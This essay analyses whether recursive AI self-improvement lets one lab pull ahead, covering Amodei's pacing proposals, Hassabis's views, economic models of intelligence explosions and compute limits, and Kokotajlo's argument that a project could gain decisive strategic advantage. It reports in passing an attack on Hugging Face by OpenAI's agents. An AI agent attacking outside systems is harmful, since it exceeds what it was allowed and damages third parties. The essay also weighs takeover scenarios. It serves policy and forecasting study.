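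Favaro and Clark expect organisations that use AI to become far more productive, but they don't predict that Anthropic or any other lab will pull far ahead of the others. They discuss competition mostly when they consider slowing down. If one lab continued while others paused, it "could inherit the lead". If only one lab paused, the main result would be a new front-runner. This worry makes most sense if the labs are close together, because a leader that nobody could catch could stop for a few months and still be ahead.

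Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause and expected to join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) overstated this proposal when it reported, as the company prepared to go public, that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. Scientific American more accurately reported Anthropic's view that leading companies should be ready to slow down. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's piece, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

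### A speed limit for self-improvement

By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down, not just have the option to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for them to improve their models more slowly, without stopping training altogether, so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, primarily because AI was getting better at building the next generation. His other reason for alarm was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

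Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside each leading company, then getting companies in democracies to coordinate, and eventually reaching an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman said he agreed about pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination would let companies gain this time without giving up their commercial advantage.

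In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

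A 60-day wait may provide less time than Amodei hopes, and on its own it probably wouldn't provide an extra year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This result depends on the takeoff model. Amodei also wants the government to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without better safeguards.

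If every lab waits, their order needn't change, but a lab that waits alone falls behind by an amount that depends on how fast the others are improving. Suppose two labs are equally capable and one pauses for six weeks. Its rival would end up about 27 per cent more capable if capability doubles every four months, and 2.6 times as capable if it doubles every month. A voluntary delay therefore sets a lab back further as self-improvement speeds up, which is a good argument for making any delay apply to everyone.

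Amodei admits that Anthropic's strategy contributes to the problem. He thinks a leading company can do more to persuade others to copy its safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set this example, though Amodei concedes that it could set one from second place. The strength of the objection depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by dropping to second. Amodei says its example would have less effect, but doesn't estimate how much less.

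### Whether Amodei changed his mind

In his 2024 footnote, Amodei expected the effect of AI helping to create better AI to be "smaller than you might imagine". He also thought factors other than intelligence would limit the speed of science outside AI. These are separate forecasts, and he seems to have changed his mind only about the first.

One could argue that he hasn't changed his mind about that either. In 2024 he was answering people who expected AI to transform the world within days, and a speed-up of 15 to 20 per cent in early 2026 was smaller than they had imagined. He told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected. But in September he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that companies had to slow down, partly because of AI's growing effect on AI research. This was the same feedback loop he had discussed in the footnote, and he now thought its effect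 was large and dangerous.

Amodei's forecast for medicine has hardly changed. In 2024, he imagined AI defeating most diseases between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, again between 2031 and 2036. He was probably repeating a familiar estimate rather than making a new one. Still, if he thought faster progress in AI labs would speed up medicine just as much, he would have had good reason to bring those dates forward.

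### Why a faster lab may not pull away

Anthropic's rivals report similar gains. OpenAI's agents were already running for about three workdays for every day its researchers worked. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei writes that this process is starting across the industry.

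Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will find it hard to catch Anthropic and OpenAI, and cites revenue, benchmark scores and OpenAI's mathematical results. But the two companies would share that lead, and each would still have to worry about the other.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos is a partial test of whether one lab's advantage compounds. The company held the model back from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by March. If private use of a better model quickly made a lab much faster than its rivals, those months should have increased its lead. Either the effect was still too weak or the other labs were speeding up as well. However,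 Amodei may have meant only the lead in models that customers could buy, in which case Anthropic could have gained some ground in research that outsiders could not see.

In November, he still described American labs as rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reports. If progress has sped up at all of them, a lead of the same few months would now be a larger gap in capability than before.

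## Google DeepMind on hard takeoff and many AGI projects

If the leading labs are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, it matters whether a small gap could suddenly become a large one. Steven Levy asked Hassabis about this in WIRED's *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (June 2025). Hassabis called it "an unknown", having just guessed that AGI would change the world gradually.

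### A lead of a few days

Levy first asked whether everything would suddenly be different once AGI existed. Hassabis said this wasn't clear to him, but that it looked like "more of an incremental shift". Factories and robots would still have to obey physical laws, so AGI might need "another decade plus" to affect much of the real world. He added that, on other theories, the change could come faster.

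Levy then paraphrased the view of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, that if China gets AGI even ten minutes before the United States, the United States can never catch up, because the leader keeps extending its lead. Levy guessed that Hassabis didn't believe this, but Hassabis wouldn't rule it out. He said that in a hard takeoff, AGI systems might write their own successors extremely fast, and a lead of a few days "could suddenly become a chasm". If self-improvement were slower, it would matter little which of two labs reached AGI first.

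These answers don't conflict. Hassabis gave a best guess about how quickly AGI would change the world, then described what would happen to a lead if AI could improve itself very fast. He didn't say how likely such fast self-improvement was. Someone who thinks a hard takeoff has a one in ten chance could give both answers, and so could someone who thinks it is nearly certain but expects factories to change slowly.

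The importance of a few days' lead depends almost entirely on how fast capability improves. If capability doubled every day, a three-day lead would make the leader eight times as capable as the follower, but if it doubled every four months, the leader would be less than 2 per cent ahead. Even with daily doubling, Schmidt's ten minutes would put the leader only about half a per cent ahead, so he or Levy was presumably exaggerating for effect. To justify "never", Schmidt would also have to explain why the follower couldn't accelerate in turn. Hassabis spoke of a chasm but didn't say that nobody could cross it.

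Levy also asked whether Google felt that it had better be first in case Schmidt was right. Hassabis talked about the intensity of the field and didn't answer directly. But he did give reasons to care who comes first even if nobody's lead grows. The first systems will carry some of the values of the people and cultures that build them, and they may be unsafe.

Two months earlier, DeepMind researchers had assumed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that progress would be approximately continuous, meaning that a modest increase in computing power or research effort wouldn't produce an enormous jump in general ability. They also thought that AI might automate research and so set off accelerating improvement.

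The two assumptions are compatible because the continuity assumption relates ability to research effort, not to time. Suppose AI rises one level each time research effort grows tenfold. If that takes five years, a follower one month behind is a sixtieth of a level behind. If AI agents take over the research and effort grows tenfold in a month, the same follower is a whole level behind, even though nobody has skipped any steps. The researchers concentrated on misuse and on AI with the wrong aims, and largely set aside risks from interactions between several organisations or AI systems. Their assumptions therefore provide little evidence about whether several developers would stay level.

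### How long the gradual change would take

Hassabis's forecast has moved closer since the WIRED interview, when he gave AGI about a 50 per cent chance of arriving within five to ten years. With another decade or more for its effects to reach the physical world, much of the change would come after 2040. According to Blizine (2026), in May 2026 he expected AGI "around 2030, plus or minus a year", and still described its arrival as a series of gradual upgrades.

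That same week, in the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in June, Hassabis told students that everything would change in the next ten years, probably more than people assume. His comparison with the Industrial Revolution implies a hundred times as much change per year, and he thought even that was probably too low.

Ten years from that conversation is 2036, only about six years after his date for AGI. This is the closest he comes to contradicting his earlier guess. He could keep both forecasts if he expects software, research and office work to change first and factories to follow in the 2040s, though a change that fast would be hard to confine to those fields.

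### What might keep humans in the loop

Hassabis and Amodei discussed AI self-improvement at Davos in January 2026, in a session recorded by the World Economic Forum. The moderator, Economist editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes, said the crux of the winner-takes-all view was closing the loop, so that AI could improve itself without people.

Amodei thought AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish. He named chips, chip manufacturing and training time as parts of the loop that AI might not be able to speed up. Even so, he found it very hard to see how closing the loop could take longer than a few years.

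Hassabis was less sure that the loop would close at all without AGI. He pointed out that people can check the output of coding and mathematics, but a chemist may have to make and test a compound to find out whether a prediction was right. He also thought AI might lack one or two ingredients of scientific creativity, above all the ability to come up with a good question or theory. Blizine reports that in May he described a test for this, in which developers would train an AI on physics up to 1901 and see whether it could reach the discoveries Einstein began publishing in 1905. Hassabis said today's systems clearly couldn't.

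Most of these obstacles would slow science more than they would slow a race between labs. Hassabis counts robotics as part of AGI, and said having hardware in the loop might limit how fast a system could improve itself. But he said of self-improvement in coding and mathematics that he could "definitely see that working". A lab could pull away from its rivals with an AI that writes excellent software for training other AIs, even if that AI never discovers a drug or operates a robot.

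The missing creativity is a better reason to doubt that a lead would compound. If the next big advance needs an idea that no existing AI can produce, the leader's agents will run experiments quickly but still wait for a person to have the idea, and that person might work for a trailing lab. Hassabis said that if self-improvement alone wasn't enough, labs would need world models, which learn how an environment behaves, and continual learning, in which an AI keeps learning after its main training. A lab in third place could be the first to make either work.

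Minton Beddoes asked whether the winner would take all or AI would be more like a normal technology, where followers can catch up. Hassabis said he definitely didn't expect a normal technology, and that the full closing of the loop was unknown. He didn't say whether followers could catch up.

Hassabis's own company had just caught up after falling behind. Minton Beddoes said that a year earlier people had seen Google DeepMind as lagging behind OpenAI. Hassabis said he had always been confident of getting back to the top, because Google had the deepest and broadest research to draw on and only needed to bring it together with the intensity of a start-up. This shows that a company with enormous resources could catch up in 2025, but it is weak evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research, because a follower's large staff of human researchers would then be much less of an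 advantage.

Google's recovery didn't last long either. By August 2026 it appeared to have delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was due in June, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). In June, Noam Shazeer, one of its senior AI engineers, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Such moves probably help keep the labs close together, because researchers take what they have learned with them. AI systems doing research on a lab's own computers can't leave for a competitor, so if AI does more of the research, followers may catch up less through hiring, though they could still try to steal or copy the model.

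At Davos, Amodei also pointed out an apparent mismatch in his own forecasts. He thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, or a little longer, but that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could take up to five years to disappear. He attributed the difference to the time employers need to replace people and workers need to adapt. He didn't expect that delay to protect anyone for long, because he feared AI's exponential progress would overwhelm people's ability to adapt.

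### What Hassabis has said about many projects

Hassabis's public remarks only loosely support the idea that he expects many AGI projects. The clearest remark comes from Davos, where he said that researchers could solve the technical risks if they had enough time and the best minds working together. He warned that they might not get this, in which case the work would be fragmented and "there'll be different projects and people will be racing each other". He was describing a possibility, and he was talking about projects that are trying to build AGI, whether or not they succeed.

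By May he was describing such a race as a fact. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes him as saying that "all the leading labs" were quite focused on AI that could speed up its own development, although systems weren't yet improving on their own.

An earlier remark sounds more like a forecast of many AGIs. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, a listener's notes on a 2024 episode of DeepMind's own podcast, covers his answer to a question about how AGI could benefit everybody. He didn't want a single system for the whole world. People and countries would have personalised AIs built on designs that researchers had proved safe. Once international cooperation had got the world to that point, "everyone can have their own AGIs", in the listener's words. The remark doesn't specify who would build these AGIs, and a single company could supply them all.

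"Many AGI projects" can mean at least three things:

- Many labs try to build AGI.
- Several labs succeed at about the same time.
- Several labs succeed and then stay roughly level.

Suppose six labs are trying to build AGI in 2028. Two of them succeed in March 2030, three weeks apart, and from then on each lab's AI doubles its own capability every week. By the time the second lab reaches AGI, the first lab's AI is eight times as capable as it was when it reached AGI. If the first lab then buys most of the available chips and the second can't keep up, the gap keeps growing. One lab gains a runaway lead even though six tried and two succeeded at nearly the same time. A compounding lead is ruled out only if the two labs are still about equally capable in, say, 2032.

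Hassabis has described many attempts to build AGI. In the WIRED interview he said labs might reach AGI at around the same time, and that this wouldn't make much difference if improvement was slow. He hasn't predicted in any of these remarks that the labs would stay level, so what he has said about many projects doesn't contradict his warning about a chasm.

He would also have preferred fewer projects. At Stanford he said that if he could have waved a magic wand, scientists would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, checking each other's ideas and understanding each step before taking the next. AGI might then have taken ten years longer. He thought the world could still have had some of the benefits before then, because researchers could have used parts of the technology to build specialised tools.

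His example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures in fifty years of laboratory work, and DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict 200 million. This is good evidence that AI can be very useful to science without being general. But protein folding had a clear objective and a public database of correct answers to learn from, and many important problems have neither.

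Hassabis blames chatbots for ending that plan. Language models worked much better than he had expected, companies found they could improve the models with money and engineering, and AI became a commercial race. So when he talks about rival projects, he is mostly describing a situation he would have liked to avoid.

### Why the last project matters too

At Davos, Hassabis also said it might be good for AI development to go a bit more slowly than even he was predicting, but that this "would require some coordination". Amodei agreed that he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline. When Minton Beddoes told him he could just slow down, he replied that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. His answer was a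 little optimistic, since it left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

At Stanford, Hassabis said AI labs face a prisoners' dilemma, in which a lab that spends longer making a model safe falls behind one that releases its model and waits to see what happens. He described two such races, one between countries and one between companies, and said the race was "pretty life or death" for the companies.

The safety of the world would depend mostly on one lab if that lab could gain a runaway lead, but it depends on every lab if many reach AGI. Suppose ten labs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 40 per cent, and making any one lab perfectly safe, whether it is the first to reach AGI or the last, only reduces it to about 37 per cent. The true figure might be lower, and the later labs might matter less, if the careful labs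 could use their own AI to contain a dangerous one.

Hassabis hasn't made the argument in quite these terms, but several of his remarks suggest a similar view. He told Levy that restricting digital systems in one place does little for overall safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he said that AI rules work only when most nations agree to them, according to Axios (2025). In July 2026, he warned that within 18 months, open-source models that no government could control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

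Hassabis proposed a remedy the same day in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates brokers in the United States. Frontier labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being sold in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. He told Axios that the leaders of the other major labs agreed with him in general terms, and he wanted the body to be running by the end of the year.

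The plan could miss dangerous models built by latecomers. It would exempt models below the frontier, and the body would keep updating the benchmarks that define the frontier. Suppose the body finds in 2027 that a leading model can help people make a biological weapon. If a start-up builds an equally capable model in 2029, after the frontier has advanced, that model might be exempt. The body could solve this by testing any model above a fixed level of dangerous ability, even if it was far behind the leaders.

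Testing before release would also do little about a compounding lead. A lab could use a new model for its own research for months before submitting it for testing, and the loop would run during those months. Only the power to coordinate a slowdown would apply during that period, and Hassabis didn't say what would trigger it.

When Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for the labs to pace themselves, Hassabis wrote that it "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work, according to NDTV's *"Governments Should Listen": Rishi Sunak Backs Calls To Slow Advanced AI Race* (2026). On 5 August, however, Hassabis had handed Google DeepMind's daily operations, including the development of Gemini, to Koray Kavukcuoglu, and had become the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His support was therefore a weaker promise about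 what Google would do than it would have been in July.

His calls for coordination don't show that he expects the labs to stay level. An agreement to slow down would be even more valuable if a hard takeoff were possible, but it would also be harder to keep. If progress is gradual, a lab that gains a month's lead by secretly breaking the agreement gets a month of extra sales. In a hard takeoff, that lead could keep growing until the lab controlled the whole industry, so every other lab would have reason to fear that somebody was already cheating.

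## Whether compute limits make both claims true

Shortages of computing power could keep a small lead from growing into control of a whole industry. They could also explain how lab leaders can expect both a lasting lead and gradual change. Perhaps no lab has enough chips for runaway progress, but the lab with the most chips stays ahead. A simple economic model of research shows how much this can explain.

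### When self-improvement accelerates

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI that makes progress by writing one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two copies of it. The next doubling takes more papers because the easiest ideas have already been found.

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs 6 papers and takes two AIs three months. The third needs 18 papers and takes four AIs four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the first takes two months, the second takes one and a half, and the model predicts infinite progress after eight months. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time, because the number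 of AIs writing them doubles.

Economists put the same idea in an equation. Let A be the level of a lab's software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can do with it. Then:

growth rate of A = c × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how much a lab gains by adding researchers, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

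Researchers use r for the ratio λ/β. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles, so they can estimate it from a period when humans did all the research. In the example with papers, r is about 0.6 when progress fizzles and 1.7 when it explodes.

### What happens to a follower

If a follower has the same computers and makes the same discoveries a month later, it stays a month behind for any value of r, but the leader's capability lead depends on r. In the table, the leader's first doubling takes a month, λ is 1, and the follower starts when the leader has doubled once.

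| r | Time the leader takes to double five times | Leader's advantage after one doubling | Leader's advantage after five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 300 days | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 | About 150 days | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | About 73 days | 2 times | 10 times |

If r is below 1, the advantage shrinks towards nothing. At exactly 1 it stays constant, and above 1 it explodes.

In a simple model, the explosion comes late. Suppose the leader's software is at A = 1/(1 − t/12) after t months, and the follower is three months behind. At month 6, the leader is at 2 and the follower at 1.33, so the leader is 1.5 times as capable. At month 11, they are at 12 and 3, a ratio of 4. At month 11.9, they are at 120 and about 3.9, a ratio of 31. For most of the year, an outsider would see two labs in a fairly close race.

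This curve is an extreme case in which ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, r would be 2, and software that started at the same pace would take 24 months to explode instead of 12. A month before the explosion, the leader would be 16 times as capable as the follower.

Software can't improve infinitely, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the physical limit for a fixed amount of hardware. If that limit were 120, the leader would reach it at month 11.9 and stop. The follower would reach it three months later, closing the 31-fold gap. So in this model, even an intelligence explosion gives the leader only a temporary advantage, unless the leader uses those three months to keep the follower from catching up.

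### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson used figures from Epoch AI that compare improvements in software with growth in the number of researchers. For computer vision, the central estimate of r was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). The central estimates for related fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, such as new abilities, they guessed that r was between 1 and 4.

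They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because all the progress in the data happened while computers were rapidly getting more powerful. That growth let researchers run more experiments, and it probably also let them try some easy ideas that had been impossible to test at smaller scales. Neither benefit would continue if the hardware stayed the same.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research, taken from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The range of uncertainty includes values on both sides of 1. The data on research effort are also poor, because counts of papers miss ideas that come from other fields or pass from universities to labs. If those contributions grew faster than the ones counted, the true r is lower. So the best evidence slightly favors an explosion when compute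 isn't a constraint, but doesn't establish that one would happen.

### When research also needs compute

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use compute. A million AI researchers with enough chips for a hundred experiments might spend most of their time deciding which hundred to run. The equation omits this limit because it treats research effort as a single quantity that more AI researchers can always increase.

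Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. If compute becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to labour, a lab minimising its costs will raise its ratio of labour to compute by a percentage equal to the elasticity. If the elasticity is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

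Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, labour and compute have equal weight, and both start at 1. The speed of research is then 1/(0.5/compute + 0.5/labour), which starts at 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Unlimited labour removes the second term, which only raises the speed to 2. For any elasticity σ below 1, the limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
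|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The elasticity matters little when AI has multiplied research labour tenfold, but enormously when AI has multiplied it a millionfold. Early measurements of how much AI speeds up a lab are therefore weak evidence of how large the speed-up will eventually be.

The absence of a limit in the last row doesn't guarantee an explosion either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions for one. If the elasticity is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If it is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, r must be above 2, higher than any of the three central estimates Chan and colleagues cite. If it is below 1, software can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible,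 because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period. The labs responded by buying so much more compute per employee that compute and researchers look like good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58.

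But research may depend on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models. Those experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

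One of these estimates allows an explosion and the other all but rules it out, and both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, and this assumption fixes that number. Another estimate for OpenAI in the same year puts experiments at 90 per cent of its research and development compute and final training runs at 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

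Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion until its late stages. Sceptics had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to about six times. He thought this was a poor guide to AI research:

- Studies of manufacturing cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times.
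- They measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones.
- Better software makes experiments cheaper, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

A sceptic could reply to the last point that only near-frontier experiments matter. Davidson answers that software kept improving over the previous decade even though the world's AI chips could run fewer and fewer of those experiments, as the largest training runs grew faster than the total chip supply. This is a good argument against the most pessimistic estimate, but it doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck, since the labs were also hiring rapidly and might have progressed faster still with more chips.

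The calculated limit also depends on which lab is the starting point. For a lab with today's computers and a single, slow researcher, the formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.67 implies that adding a billion geniuses could make it only four times as fast. Existing labs are already far more than four times as fast as that lab would be. Equal weights might describe today's labs reasonably well, but nobody has shown that they do.

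Davidson's best guess was an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, in less than a year and on existing hardware, software could improve as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would allow. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They think the limited data point against a software explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier models grow, but it is unclear whether experiments do. Tadepalli's October 2026 model doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only the conditions under which AI can replace human research labour, and Tadepalli leaves shortages of experimental compute for later work.

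### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues asked whether existing AI is good enough to keep its own progress accelerating. The group includes Whitfill and Wu, whose earlier results it describes as inconclusive. It therefore tried to avoid the question of substitution by looking at how much research a lab gains from a better model.

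The simple equation assumed that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises research effort by 1 per cent. The increase should be smaller while people still do much of the work. Progress then sustains its own acceleration only if r multiplied by that increase is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They calculated that, to meet that condition, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make a lab's research 15 per cent more productive.

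They estimate that the true figure is about 9 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, its staff went from seeing no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people overestimate their own productivity and labour is only one of the things research needs. On these figures, a 1 per cent improvement in software brings about 0.56 per cent more research effort, which isn't enough.

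However, this conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software progress from threefold to tenfold a year. If it were tenfold and research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point. Anthropic's staff would then need to be only a little over three times as productive for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each new point to help more than the last, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the newest models.

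Some evidence suggests that AI labour runs into limits quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars had been spent on each attempt. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The agents' early plateau might be due more to the weakness of present agents than to a shortage of compute, and better agents could overcome it.

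Better software may also need bigger computers to be useful. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of that compute and the quality of its algorithms. A lab with 100 units of compute gains nothing by improving its algorithms beyond 100, while a lab with 200 units can keep improving them until its model is four times as capable as the first lab's best. But labs may have developed algorithms that need large computers because they expected to have them. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that need less compute.

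### A lead that comes from owning chips

If compute is the bottleneck and AI labour is plentiful, research effort is proportional to compute. A leader with twice the follower's compute then advances about twice as fast from any given level of software, so it reaches each level in about half the time. It needs about one year to reach a level that takes the follower two, and about two years to reach one that takes the follower four.

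The follower therefore keeps falling further behind in months, but the capability gap settles at a factor of 2^r, or 2 if r is 1, because the leader also reaches the harder ideas first. Under unrestricted self-improvement, the lag in months stays constant, but the capability gap can grow explosively.

The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months. If two labs' stocks both grow at that rate and one lab has half as much as the other, the smaller lab has the compute that the larger one had about seven months ago. If it uses its compute equally well, its capabilities should also be about seven months behind for as long as the ratio lasts. In spring 2026, the companies outside the leading group trailed by roughly four to eight and a half months. Differences in compute could explain lags of that size, but so could differences in talent, secrecy and release timing.

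Limited compute therefore slows every lab's progress while giving an advantage to the lab that has the most. That lab could stay ahead for years while AI improved smoothly, and in that sense compute limits can make both claims true. But this lead comes from owning more chips, so it would exist even if AI did none of the research. It also doesn't compound, because being ahead doesn't make the leader any faster.

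A lead could become a runaway lead if a better model earned the money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and note that it can operate within a single company as well as across an economy. If the leader has twice the follower's compute and a model twice as capable, the gap will grow if the leader then gets three times as much money as the follower to spend on chips. It will shrink if the leader gets only one and a half times as much. The outcome depends on whether customers and investors reward a better model more than proportionally, and nobody has measured this well.

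Davidson's best guess implies a mixture of the two kinds of lead. While AI labour grew from ten to a thousand times its original amount, the first lab to automate research would speed up a great deal. Once it approached the limit set by its chips, compute would matter more than who had started first. A slower rival with twice as many chips might therefore overtake a small lab that had opened up a large gap.

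### What could close the gap

The labs in these models learn nothing from each other, but real labs read the same papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's products. This movement of ideas, which makes r hard to estimate, also makes a lead hard to keep. If a follower gets 90 ideas a year from outside and finds 10 itself, a leader with twice the compute might get the same 90 and find 20. The leader would then advance only 10 per cent faster.

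Copying limits how many months followers are behind the leader, but not necessarily how far behind they are in capability. If followers could reproduce each of the leader's advances within four months, but capability doubled every week, the leader could still be more than 100,000 times as capable. Copying can prevent a runaway lead only if it speeds up as research does.

Investors can also pay for a follower's chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment covers most of what the labs spend, even though the labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Investors might help a company keep up with the leader for years before it earned enough to cover its costs, and a rich parent company could do the same. But they will do so only while they think it can catch up.

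The leader may also have trouble turning money into compute. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects. A company trying to build twice as much as its rivals will presumably face more opposition, though a general shortage of sites could protect whoever built first.

### Kokotajlo's slow route to a decisive lead

A lead that looks modest might still be enough to dominate the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, then argued that one project could still become able to overpower everyone else.

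He observed that several times in history, military technology had changed so much in 30 years that a single great power could have defeated the whole world of 30 years before. Germany in 1939, for example, could have beaten every army of 1910 combined. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should give as large an advantage as 30 years did then. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

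Too many secrets leaked during the Industrial Revolution for any country to gain a 30-year lead. England tried to keep its machines from reaching other countries, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs past customs officers. An AI company would have far fewer people to watch and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union didn't build an atomic bomb until four years after the United States did.

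The leader could use everybody else's published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so it wouldn't need to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain this power at 30 per cent or more, but he didn't claim that the project would use it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to have nearly the opposite effect. They thought that commercial developers would license copies of their AI for many uses, and that competitors would have time to catch up. Many parties would then have powerful AI, and the balance of power might change less.

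Another objection is that secrecy is expensive. If AI were transforming the economy, a company that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with companies that did, and it would still have to buy chips, electricity and data from the rest of the world. This objection is especially persuasive if compute is the bottleneck, because a secret algorithm is of limited use without a data centre. But a company can sell what its AI produces without revealing how the AI works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could also fund a secret project by taxing everyone else's AI.

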